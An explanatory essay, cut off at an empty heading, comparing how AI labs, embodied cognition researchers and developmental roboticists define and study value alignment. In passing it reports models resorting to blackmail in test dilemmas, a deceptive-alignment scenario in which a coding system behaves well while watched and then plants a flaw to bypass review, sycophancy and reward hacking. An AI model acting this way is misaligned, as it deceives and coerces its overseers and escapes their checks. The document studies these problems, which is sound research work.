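# How cognitive scientists and roboticists understand AI value alignment, compared with machine-learning labs

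## The research groups and what each means by alignment

Value alignment is the problem of making the behaviour or aims of an artificial intelligence (AI) system fit human values. The best-known work on it comes from the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their researchers treat it mainly as a problem of training and supervising a capable model so that it does what people intend. Researchers who study minds in living bodies, or who build robots that learn the way infants do, begin by asking how anything comes to have values at all. Some of them doubt that a system with no body and no needs can have values of its own.

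Researchers don't agree on what "alignment" means. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that their definitions were "diverse and often shallow", and that some papers gave none. Some papers meant matching a machine's mathematical objective to a person's. Others stated a broad goal with no way of reaching it, and one group meant a preference among norms. The review limited its database search to computer science, so the definitions vary this much even in a sample with few biologists or roboticists. The review defines alignment as an ongoing process in which people and machines put abstract values into practice in varied settings while different groups make conflicting demands.

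### The alignment labs

The alignment labs are the teams working on alignment at AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, together with institutes that share their methods, such as the British government's AI Security Institute. McKinlay and colleagues found that papers on alignment began to appear in earnest around 2015. In 2016 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and colleagues listed practical safety problems in machine learning, including a reward that fails to capture what the designer wanted. That year Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described alignment as a game in which a robot must work out a person's objective while helping to achieve it. Both papers assume that a person has an intention and that a machine may get it wrong, and the labs still work from that assumption.

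Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the most careful current definition from a lab in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which lays out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They plan for a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, so it need not have a body. They call a system misaligned when it "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developers".

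Under this definition, a system "knowingly" produces a harmful output if the reason for that output lies within the system or its training, even if the model could never put the reason into words and researchers could find it only by probing the model's internal activity. The system doesn't have to want or feel anything. A lending system that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned because the bias is in the model. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, it has made a mistake but is not misaligned.

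Shah and colleagues also measure alignment narrowly, against the developers' intent, and they acknowledge that other writers include much more under the term. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* uses a looser standard, "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent", which leaves open what to do when those four conflict. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, goes further than either and asks for good values that the model holds as its own. It still asks Claude, for now, to put leaving legitimate human oversight intact above its broader ethics, because training is imperfect and a given model may have turned out badly without anyone noticing.

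### How a lab trains and supervises a model

A language model starts as a network of adjustable connections. In pretraining, developers feed it text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce the model's prediction errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world and how people write, but which developers have not yet trained to act as an assistant.

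Developers shape the model's behaviour in post-training. They may first train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare several answers to the same request and mark the best one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The main model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model to produce answers that score higher. For mathematics and code, automatic checks of correctness can replace the human raters.

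The procedure's weakness is that it rewards what raters approve of, which may differ from what is true or good. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which users told a model whether they liked an argument before asking it to assess the argument, and its assessment matched theirs 80% of the time.

Feedback based on written principles replaces some of the human comparisons. Anthropic has trained Claude this way since 2023. The company writes down what it wants, and the model generates training material from that text. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the material includes conversations where the principles matter, answers that follow them, and rankings of possible answers. An earlier version of the document was a list of separate principles, but the January 2026 version gives reasons because Anthropic thinks a model trained on reasons will cope better with cases that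 no rule covers.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* offers some evidence for that theory. In tests that placed models in fictional dilemmas, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Almost all of the alignment training for that generation had been RLHF on ordinary chat, without software tools, and it did not carry over to a model acting on its own. Training on examples of good conduct in very similar dilemmas cut the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote those examples so that the answers also included deliberation about values, the rate fell to 3%. Training on a far smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and wanted advice, worked just as well.

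Later Claude models never resorted to blackmail in this test, but a perfect score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a nearly perfect score after training on similar scenarios, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic says that aligning highly intelligent models is an unsolved problem, and that its audits cannot yet rule out that a model would choose to take catastrophic action.

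All of these methods need someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily judge unaided. Shah and colleagues, who call it amplified oversight, give the example of a person trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. One remedy is to train two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's answers, including subtle errors, while a human judge decides. This approach rests on the hope that hard questions can be broken down into ones that people can judge, and Shah and colleagues admit that people may be systematically biased even on these simpler questions.

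The labs also use safeguards borrowed from computer security in case training fails. They treat the model as an untrusted insider, limit its access, log what it does and have other systems watch it. Teams of testers try to provoke bad behaviour before release.

Shah and colleagues are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that its makers did not want, behaves well while they are watching, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve that goal. They illustrate it with a coding system that earns reward each time its changes go live. The system learns to get changes accepted, which is close to writing good code but is a different goal. Once the developers trust it and loosen their checks, it plants a flaw that lets it release code without review. In 2025 they thought the chain of events leading to deceptive alignment could be anything from very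 unlikely to plausible, since they had seen systems learn unintended goals, but not long-term ones.

### Embodied cognition, enactivism and neuroscience

Embodied cognition is a family of theories that hold that thinking depends on having a body that acts in the world. Its best-known branch, enactivism, dates from 1991, when the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published *The Embodied Mind*. They rejected the standard view of the time, that the brain takes in data, builds an internal model of the world and computes a plan from it. They argued that a living being brings forth a meaningful world through its actions.

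*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) traces the ideas, which predate the name, to philosophers such as Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and to the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals perceive their surroundings in terms of what they can do there. For example, the scene shifts right when the eyes move left, and seeing consists partly in mastering such patterns. Similarly, people learn how a texture feels by moving a hand across it.

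Rodney Brooks applied the same idea to robots, also in 1991. In his behaviour-based robots, many simple routines linked sensing directly to movement, and their interaction produced coherent behaviour without a central map of the world. His slogan was "the world is its own best model", because a robot that can sense its surroundings again has little need to store a description of them.

Rafiee and Sutton use a traffic light to show what they think mainstream AI lacks. A system that has watched enough video can predict the order of green, yellow and red. But when the light breaks, the system has not learned how to stop the traffic, because it has only tracked a pattern and never intervened in one. This objection applies more to systems that learn only by watching than to models that labs now train by reinforcement on the results of their own actions. Rafiee and Sutton themselves see reinforcement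 learning as closer to enactivism than other areas of AI are.

Rafiee and Sutton's more fundamental objection, about values, is that a language model can't judge its own success and that its standard of success isn't its own. An organism's standard comes from having to keep itself alive (enactivists call this self-production autopoiesis). The first claim is open to dispute, since Claude already ranks its own responses for training. The second is harder to dispute, because people wrote the document Claude uses to rank them.

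Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, defines alignment almost as the labs do. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he describes the problem as ensuring that AI systems "reliably understand and realize our true human intentions" without unintended harm. But he disagrees with the labs about where the danger lies. He traces values to the needs of organisms that must work to stay alive, and concludes that language models, which have no such needs, have no motive to dominate anyone. His remaining worry is whether they will intelligently apply the human values they have picked up from text.

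A group that includes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio starts from much the same biology but is far less reassured. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) fear that machines that look after old people or work in disaster zones will fail in unfamiliar conditions and will have no motivation of their own to protect anybody. They suggest that "robust alignment might only emerge from something that experiences these conditions of embodiment". The conditions are vulnerability, meaning that the world can damage the agent, and mortality, meaning that some damage is final. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, along with a mathematical framework.

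Researchers on the embodied side disagree about what the greatest danger is. Heylighen sees the lack of a drive to survive as a source of safety, while Christov-Moore and colleagues want to build that drive into AI. Many in the labs would consider such a drive the hazard they are trying to prevent.

### Developmental robotics

Developmental robotics builds robots that learn in stages, through bodily and social experience, as children do. It took shape around 2003, when Lungarella and Metta surveyed the emerging field in *Beyond Gazing, Pointing, and Reaching*. Engineers hoped to learn from infants how to make more adaptable machines, and psychologists hoped to test theories of infancy by building them into robots. The survey included only work that used physical robots, not simulations, and drew on a theory of development.

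Developmental roboticists begin with a body, such as a head with moving cameras or a humanoid torso with an arm. One such robot poked objects and learned that a toy car rolls along when pushed the right way, while a bottle tends to roll sideways. These robots learn in stages. Lungarella and a colleague had a small humanoid learn to swing like a pendulum, and compared letting it use two joints from the start with freezing the joints and releasing them gradually. The robot benefited from starting out immature, with its joints frozen, because using both at once made its movements less likely to settle into a shared rhythm with the forces around it and made it easier to disturb.

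The robot also needs a built-in mechanism that responds to salient events and strengthens or weakens learning accordingly. Roboticists of the period called this a value system. Its signal comes from inside the agent, although a designer still chose the mechanism. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the signal typically comes from the environment.

Finally, two robotics projects involved a caregiver. In one, Cynthia Breazeal and Brian Scassellati built an infant-like robot whose facial expressions helped regulate how intensely a person played with it. In the other, a robot learned to follow a person's gaze while its sensing matured and the caregiver changed the criteria for success.

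The early roboticists studied how competence grows in looking, reaching, swinging and babbling, skills far removed from moral conduct. They wanted machines with more autonomy. McKinlay and colleagues found that autonomy is among the most prominent reasons computer scientists give for worrying about alignment. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), a newer biological account, connects the two concerns. It raises the possibility that embodied systems trained among people would come to share human values more naturally than systems trained on text.

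### Computational cognitive science, and people who cross over

Computational cognitive science, which builds mathematical models of how people learn, judge and decide, sits between these camps. Its researchers often share the labs' tools and sense of urgency. In their workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues want AI systems to act consistently with human values even when nobody is monitoring them, a definition of alignment that most lab researchers could accept.

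They are less sure that alignment has a fixed target, because human values depend on context, differ between cultures and change over time, sometimes under the influence of technology. They ask questions that apply even to machines without bodies: what alignment should aim at, how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, how dealing with AI changes what people value, and what human ratings measure.

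Several people belong to more than one group. Christopher Summerfield, one of the proposal's organisers, is a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford and a research director at the AI Security Institute. Noah Goodman, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, agreed to speak at the workshop and co-wrote Google DeepMind's safety plan with Shah and colleagues. Richard Sutton, who joins Rafiee in arguing for an enactive AI, is a founder of reinforcement learning, the "RL" in RLHF. Joel Lehman, a machine-learning researcher, co-wrote the paper on vulnerability and mortality with Damasio.

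The group names describe tendencies, and a researcher's employer is a poor guide to what they think values are. Ideas also cross between groups. Askell and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, see some likeness between shaping Claude and raising a child. They add that Anthropic has much greater influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and that it has a commercial incentive.

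## What citations, venues and co-authorship show

A few people, including Christopher Summerfield and Richard Sutton, work on both sides, but such well-known examples can give a false idea of how much the two sides read each other. Citations and co-authorship help check this. There seems to be no published study of how often the alignment labs and embodied cognitive science cite each other or write papers together, so the evidence has to come from studies of related questions and the reference lists of individual papers.

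### Psychology in language-model research

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Incomplete Bridge*, traced which psychology publications language-model researchers cite. They collected 25,843 papers from seven leading venues for machine learning and language processing, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 3,962 mentioned language models in the title or abstract. About a quarter of those (1,006) cited at least one work of psychology, and together they cited 2,544 such works.

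An algorithm grouped the psychology works by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, and the researchers named the groups with a language model's help. Two groups received the most citations, in roughly equal numbers. One covers psychological measurement together with judgement and decision-making, and the other covers the brain and cognitive mechanisms behind learning and creativity. Research on language came next, followed by social cognition, which includes emotion, morality and culture. Education and the psychology of mental health were far behind. None of the six groups focuses on the body's role in thinking, though with such broad groups, a small literature on it could be included in a larger one.

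Four of the ten most cited works provide tools for measurement: Joseph Fleiss's and Jacob Cohen's statistics for how far raters agree, Charles Spearman's measure of correlation, and Rensis Likert's scale for recording attitudes. Three concern theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want: David Premack and Guy Woodruff's paper on chimpanzees, Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues' on autistic children, and Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner's on young children's grasp of false beliefs. The other three are Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's paper on biases in judgement, Robert French's on how neural networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones, and David Krathwohl's revision of a standard classification of educational goals.

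A citation to psychology is often very weak evidence that the field influenced a paper. A researcher who pays people to rate chatbot answers and reports how well the raters agreed will probably cite Cohen or Fleiss for the agreement statistic, without using any theory of the mind.

The study may also undercount, because Jiang and colleagues included a work only if the database Semantic Scholar tagged it as psychology and not also as computer science. That rule excludes much of computational cognitive science, the field closest to the labs, because its papers often belong to both. The true share of papers that draw on the study of the mind is therefore likely to be above a quarter. The tags are also uneven, since French's paper is about neural networks but counted as psychology. The study also covers language-model research in general, not only alignment.

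Citations to psychology rose markedly from about July 2023, but the growth slowed in the second half of 2024. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the field may by then have absorbed the core of psychology. Or researchers may have settled on a handful of familiar theories, a habit Jiang and colleagues warn against.

### How alignment researchers define values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment, using a scheme that drew on philosophy, anthropology and sociology. They found that most of the papers do not define values. The papers rely heavily on "preferences" as a substitute, which Ahmed and colleagues think can reduce complex, culturally situated ideas to a choice between two options. They add that alignment researchers seldom consult the disciplines outside computer science that have long studied values.

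An engineer can show that a training method works without a theory of values, and many of these papers may need only a working measure. But somebody still has to decide what the raters should compare. Ahmed and colleagues also worry that people could have fewer ways to contest the values in a model as developers replace human raters with synthetic data and model judges. Their scheme has its own bias because it comes from the humanities and social sciences, so the finding that a definition is missing is not evidence that biology or robotics would supply a better one.

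McKinlay and colleagues, who found that alignment is loosely defined, reviewed a different sample. They searched Scopus, a database of scholarly publications, for finished computer-science papers in English up to November 2023, and got 734 results. Screening left 128 papers, and they added 44 from the bibliographies. They read the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172 and analysed 85 in full. Only one person coded the papers, so we can't tell how far a second reader would have agreed.

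At the full-text stage, the reviewers meant to keep only papers that both tried to define value alignment and discussed the difficulty of achieving it. If definitions are shallow or missing even in those papers, they are probably worse in the wider field.

The same review contains some evidence that alignment researchers do consider the mind. One of its six themes is cognitive processes in people and machines, including how people learn values and use them to make decisions. The share of papers addressing each theme stayed roughly constant over the years. But a search of finished publications will miss much of the labs' work, which often appears first as a preprint or a web page.

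### Who writes with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures the split between AI safety, which includes most of what the labs call alignment, and AI ethics, which deals with matters such as bias and accountability in systems already in use. It does not measure the split between the labs and embodied cognitive science. All twelve conferences in its data are in AI, machine learning or language processing, so a developmental roboticist who publishes only in robotics would not appear.

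One study started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025, filtered them by keyword and then with a language model, and kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. It labelled papers that matched only safety keywords as safety and those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics. The remaining 9.5% were mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp.

That number overstates how separate the camps are, because 51% of these authors had published work that matched both sets of keywords. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the camps. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 86.4% when the labels were shuffled at random. A few prolific people connect most of this network however it is labelled, so the concentration is weak evidence of a divide.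 Better evidence is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were linked within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

Co-authorship is a limited measure, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. Researchers can read and use other people's work without writing papers with them.

A group of doctoral students in social science studied co-authorship in 200 prominent AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which they picked by hand. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced more of them than any other institutions, but ranked well below elite universities on a measure of links to well-connected institutions. This suggests that lab researchers work largely with their own colleagues. People with more than one affiliation, most of whom had changed sector in mid-career, made up less than 10% of the authors but over 60% of the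 quarter who most often linked others together.

This preliminary result comes from a small sample of work that practitioners regard as canonical, and a broader sample could look different. It also covers only the labs' ties to the rest of AI safety, and their ties to cognitive science could be weaker or stronger.

### A hand count of reference lists

A small sample of reference lists, compiled by hand, can help fill the gap. The main lab source is Google DeepMind's safety plan by Shah and colleagues. Its bibliography is long and alphabetical, so the sample includes only 157 consecutive entries, from AllenAI to Douillard.

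On the other side, the sample includes the full lists of four papers, including Heylighen on the origin of values and Rafiee and Sutton on enactive AI. *A Marr-Inspired Framework for Raising “Good” Robots* (Hamburg, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) proposes robots that people would raise to be helpful and cooperative. *From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) describes a robot that turns a person's request into internal drives.

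Each work counts once, under the field that its title and place of publication suggest. Work on making AI models safe, or on AI systems that pursue unwanted goals, counts as alignment. Work on minds, brains, living bodies or robots counts as cognitive science or robotics. The sorting involves judgement, and five lists are far too few to support a general percentage.

| Paper | Entries in the sample | Entries from the other side's fields | arXiv preprints |
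|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 157 | 4 | 59 |
| Hamburg and colleagues | 76 | 0 | 5 |
| Heylighen | 105 | 19 | 7 |
| Rafiee and Sutton | 62 | 0 | 2 |
| Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues | 22 | 1 | 2 |

The four entries in the DeepMind sample are a 1984 paper on one-to-one tutoring, a book on the psychology of using computers, a report on consciousness in AI, and a paper on safe navigation for autonomous machines. None is about embodied cognition or developmental robotics. Rodney Brooks, Cynthia Breazeal and Antonio Damasio would fall within this stretch of the alphabet, but none appears. The plan is older than the three 2026 papers in the table, so it could not have cited them, but it could have cited Brooks's best-known work on robots, which was published more than thirty years ago.

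A survey of the field shows the same pattern. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) opens with an account of how misalignment arises and cites mostly machine-learning research and writing on the risks of AI. Ji and colleagues cite the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, which Richard Sutton co-wrote, for the mathematics of reward, without discussing enactivism.

Rafiee and Sutton's paper cites no alignment literature. Of its 62 references, 28 are to AI and machine learning, 27 to philosophy and the sciences of the mind, and 7 to robotics. The paper therefore connects AI with the study of the mind, but its AI references are mainly to reinforcement learning and older work on planning and perception. The closest it comes to the debate over AI's harms is citing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of large language models, for a point about pattern recognition.

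The gap is more surprising for Hamburg and colleagues because they explicitly want robots aligned with human values, yet none of the 76 works they cite comes from the alignment literature. Nineteen of the titles mention active inference, the theory that agents perceive and act to keep their observations close to what they expect and prefer. Eighteen mention robots, and six mention both.

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues cite 17 works on robotics and 5 on machine learning and language processing, including a survey of RLHF. When they refer to the alignment literature "beyond robotics", they cite Romero and Duro's co-written preprint about robots. Romero or Duro co-wrote 8 of the 22 cited works.

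Yet this group depends heavily on what the labs build. OpenAI's models describe the scene for the robot, transcribe the user's speech and write the formulas for the robot's drives. The paper also cites two of Google's robot-control systems, SayCan and RT-2. Alex Irpan, who co-wrote the SayCan paper, later co-wrote DeepMind's safety plan. So the roboticists know the labs' engineering well but have made little use of their alignment research.

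That can cause practical problems. In one task, the robot should put a red apple on the right side of a table, and the drive for that step falls to zero whenever the apple is far enough to the right. Under that formula, the drive would also be zero if the apple went over the right-hand edge. Alignment researchers have studied such loopholes for years. They call exploiting them reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designer wanted. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues had an expert check the formulas by hand, but they cite none of the main papers on the problem.

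Heylighen is the exception among the four. His 19 alignment references include the survey by Ji and colleagues and works by Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to establish the idea that advanced AI could escape human control. A looser rule would also count several works on superintelligence and on chatbots' moral reasoning. He cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky largely to disagree with them. Only one of the 19, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, lists an AI developer as its author, so he engages much more with the philosophical argument that AI is dangerous than with what the labs are doing about the danger.

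A missing citation doesn't prove that a researcher is unaware of the work. A DeepMind researcher may know Brooks's robots but consider them irrelevant to a plan for securing language models, and a roboticist may think RLHF has little to offer a machine that learns by moving. But both sides make claims about alignment in general, and in this small sample most do so without testing them against the other side's work.

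### Where each side publishes

Publishing habits account for some of this. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had to collect papers differently for each field when they compared it with AI ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. For ethics, they used the proceedings of two conferences, 1,770 papers in all. For safety, they added 1,397 papers, found through the websites of labs, institutes and individual researchers, to an earlier collection of 383. They left out blog posts, which rarely carry usable publication data, although they note that the newest safety research often appears in blogs and preprints.

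Alignment researchers publish at the big machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They also post papers on arXiv, a free online archive that does not require peer review, and write for company blogs and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. The DeepMind sample includes all of these. Of its 157 entries, ten are NeurIPS or ICML papers and 59 are arXiv preprints. Seven are pieces that Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, self-published online, including one comment on someone else's post. Ji and colleagues even cite Code Bullet, a YouTube channel about programming, for an example of a faulty simulator.

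Researchers on the embodied side use other venues, including CogSci, the annual conference of the Cognitive Science Society. Developmental roboticists meet at ICDL, the International Conference on Development and Learning, and many publish in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems*. *Adaptive Behavior* covers animals and artificial agents, and *Science Robotics* covers robotics as a whole. None of these five venues appears in the DeepMind sample. Four of the 22 works in Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues' list come from ICDL or the IEEE journal, and none come from NeurIPS or ICML.

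Preprints also make up only 6% of the entries in the embodied papers' reference lists (16 of 265), compared with 38% in the DeepMind sample. Some of the preprints later appeared at conferences, so the difference partly reflects how people cite. The embodied side is also changing its habits, as Heylighen, Rafiee and Sutton, and Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues all put their own papers on arXiv.

Publication speed matters when the systems under study keep changing. Authors can post a preprint as soon as they finish it, whereas journal reviewers may take months and then ask for revisions. Hamburg and colleagues published in the IEEE journal in 2025, but their text still describes a supercomputer as due to start work in 2024. Machine-learning conferences also take time. Roytburg and Miller posted their study of safety and ethics in December 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of a conference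 on safe and ethical AI in July 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 about six months apart, so a paper about one model can easily appear after the next one is out.

With slower review, outside readers can catch errors before publication, and a theory of how infants acquire values will not become outdated when a new chatbot is released. But a lab team that must choose a training method within a month will look first at what other labs have posted recently.

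Length limits differ across these formats. Conferences on both sides limit the number of pages, and authors with little space tend to cite what their reviewers are likely to know. Hamburg and colleagues introduce brain-like computer chips, active inference, child development and a simulation in eleven pages. Online publications have no such limit. The survey by Ji and colleagues runs to nearly sixty pages before its references, and by February 2024 they had released a fourth version and promised further updates. A forum comment can make one point in a paragraph and still appear in a major lab's bibliography.

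The venues also have different audiences. Reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML mostly work on machine learning, and they often expect a new method to beat older ones on a shared test. Readers of the IEEE journal expect a connection to biology or psychology, and preferably a robot. Hamburg and colleagues test their proposal on simulated young animals that first huddle together and later comfort one another. This makes sense to people who study development, but an engineer would have to do a lot of work to find a change to a language model in it. Roboticists have the opposite problem with lab papers, because the system under study usually has no sensors or limbs. Joint events can help, and the workshop that Voudouris and colleagues proposed for CogSci 2026 is one attempt.

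Outsiders may also have trouble finding the work. A roboticist who searches a database of journals and conferences will miss the forum posts and company pages where alignment researchers argue much of their case. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), a study of the field's literature, found that researchers spread their ideas across different media to exchange them faster, which makes the field opaque to newcomers. The study also trained a program on known alignment articles, and the writing was recognisable enough for the program to pick out relevant articles that were not in the original collection.

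## Words the two sides use in different senses

Roboticists who read the labs' papers will find familiar words used in unfamiliar senses. Jiang and colleagues give the example of "attention", which to a psychologist means noticing some things and missing others, while in a language model it is a calculation of how much weight to give each piece of text when processing another. The differences matter more for "alignment", "reward", "grounding", "embodiment" and "safety", because people base arguments about human values on these words, whereas few people would base one on the confusion over "attention".

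### Alignment

Even machine-learning researchers use "alignment" for competing aims, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the task people give it. Others call it aligned if it doesn't make harmful social trends worse, and those who fear a takeover call it aligned if it isn't working towards outcomes people don't want. A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers wished, is aligned in the first sense, but not in the second if it gets those clicks by polarising its users.

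People's intentions are an ambiguous standard for measuring a system. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result the user would have endorsed. The paper therefore argues for setting the target in advance, because otherwise people can reconstruct the intention from whatever happened.

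"Alignment" also names a stage in developing a model. Jiang and colleagues list "alignment tuning" as one kind of post-training, which includes RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In this sense, an "aligned" model is one that has been through alignment tuning, regardless of the result.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that the public hears "alignment" as a promise of moral harmony, while developers work with much narrower measures. A company can then benefit from the broader meaning and fall back on the technical one when critics object, even if nobody intended to deceive. Ahmed and colleagues report that the European Parliament based its choice of an AI system on Anthropic's claim that its method of training on written principles is value-aligned.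 That claim is fairly easy to check as a description of the training procedure but very hard to check as a description of the model's values.

Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists often use "alignment" without referring to values. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. Its co-authors include researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so people at the labs know this usage too.

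Representational similarity analysis is a common way to measure how closely a person's representations align with a network's. Researchers show both the same pictures or sentences and record the responses, perhaps with a brain scanner for the person and by reading out one layer of the network. For each system, they then make a table of how much the responses to every pair of items differ. If the person's brain responds similarly to a cat and a dog but very differently to a hammer, and the network does the same, the two tables will correlate. Researchers don't have to match individual brain cells to units in the network. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues used the method to compare monkeys recorded with electrodes to people recorded with a scanner.

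A network can represent things much as people do and still behave differently, or behave like people while representing things differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare the second case to two sorting programs that produce the same list by different steps. They class RLHF as a way of aligning outputs. Some embodied theorists would object to measuring how closely representations match, because they follow Rodney Brooks in locating intelligence in an agent's interactions with its surroundings. Muttenthaler and colleagues reply that making a network's representations more human-like can help it generalise, which is a practical defence but doesn't answer the philosophical objection.

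A model can score well on one kind of alignment and badly on the other. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, trained four models on 251,334 crowd-sourced moral judgements of everyday actions. With DPO, the models soon gave the right verdict 69% to 78% of the time, but their internal grouping of actions came no closer to the human pattern. When the researchers trained the internal grouping directly, its correlation with the human pattern rose from about 0.05 to between 0.24 and 0.28, while the verdicts improved only slightly or not at all. Training the grouping also made the models better at resisting disguised harmful requests, whereas DPO made them worse. A correlation of 0.28 is still weak, and each judgement came from a single annotator.

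*Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) reports that across 14 open models, training to follow instructions improved both task performance and how closely the models matched people's brain responses to sentences.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) uses "misaligned" to describe how a language model relates to human brain activity, not its values. Merlin and Toneva trained models to discard information that helps predict the brain scans of people reading stories. These models generally did worse across more than 200 language tests than models trained on the same scans in shuffled order. A safety researcher who saw only the word "misaligned" might expect models that lie or sabotage, and might take the result as evidence that bad values make a model less competent.

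In robotics, alignment can mean that a machine's words match its actions. Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, trained a model that describes each step as it directs a robot arm, for example "move the green circle near to the green star". The model produces several pairs of descriptions and movements, a second model scores how well each pair fits the scene, and the training favours the best pair over the worst. The method resembles the labs' preference training, but it checks only that words and actions are consistent, so a robot that accurately described a harmful action, such as spilling hot tea on someone, would still pass.

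Psychologists of dialogue use "alignment" in their own sense. In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (2004), Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that speakers' linguistic representations become aligned at many levels, largely automatically. For instance, partners in an earlier maze game settled on a shared scheme for describing locations. According to *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), people typing to one company's language models picked up the models' vocabulary and style about as much as people do from each other. "Users align with chatbots" fairly summarizes that result, but someone from a lab could think it means that users adopt the chatbots' values. In *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025), Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues raise the separate concern that people who adapt to a chatbot's averaged style may lose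 some of their linguistic diversity.

### Reward

In machine learning, reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a system. Rafiee and Sutton contrast it with the signal in a simple control system, which measures only how far the current state is from a target. A reinforcement learner can evaluate an action by its eventual results.

Neuroscientists study rewards that animals seek. Things such as food, water and warmth are innately rewarding, while others, such as money, become rewarding through learning. How rewarding something is also depends on the animal's condition, so a thirsty rat will work harder for water than one that has just drunk.

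A trained language model need not have reward as a goal. Suppose a reward model gives flattering answers higher scores, so that training makes flattery more likely. The score usually doesn't appear in the text the language model reads, and once training ends there may be no score to pursue, but the tendency to flatter remains. Jha and colleagues note more generally that the goals a system learns need not match the ones its designers specified.

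In SimPO, the preference-training method that Wulff and colleagues use, the "reward" for an answer is based on the average log-probability the model gives to the pieces of text in it. This reward rises when the model becomes more likely to produce the answer, so the word doesn't imply that the model receives anything.

This doesn't rule out a model learning to pursue reward. A model that learned how it was scored and aimed for high scores would also do well in training, so researchers can't tell from good scores alone which tendency a model has acquired.

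"Training rewarded the chatbot for flattery" is therefore true in the engineer's sense of "rewarded", but false if it means that the chatbot got something it needed or enjoyed. A neuroscientist could wrongly infer that the chatbot craves approval and will work to get more. An engineer can make the opposite mistake with animals by treating food as a score given from outside and forgetting that food is rewarding because the animal is hungry.

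### Grounding

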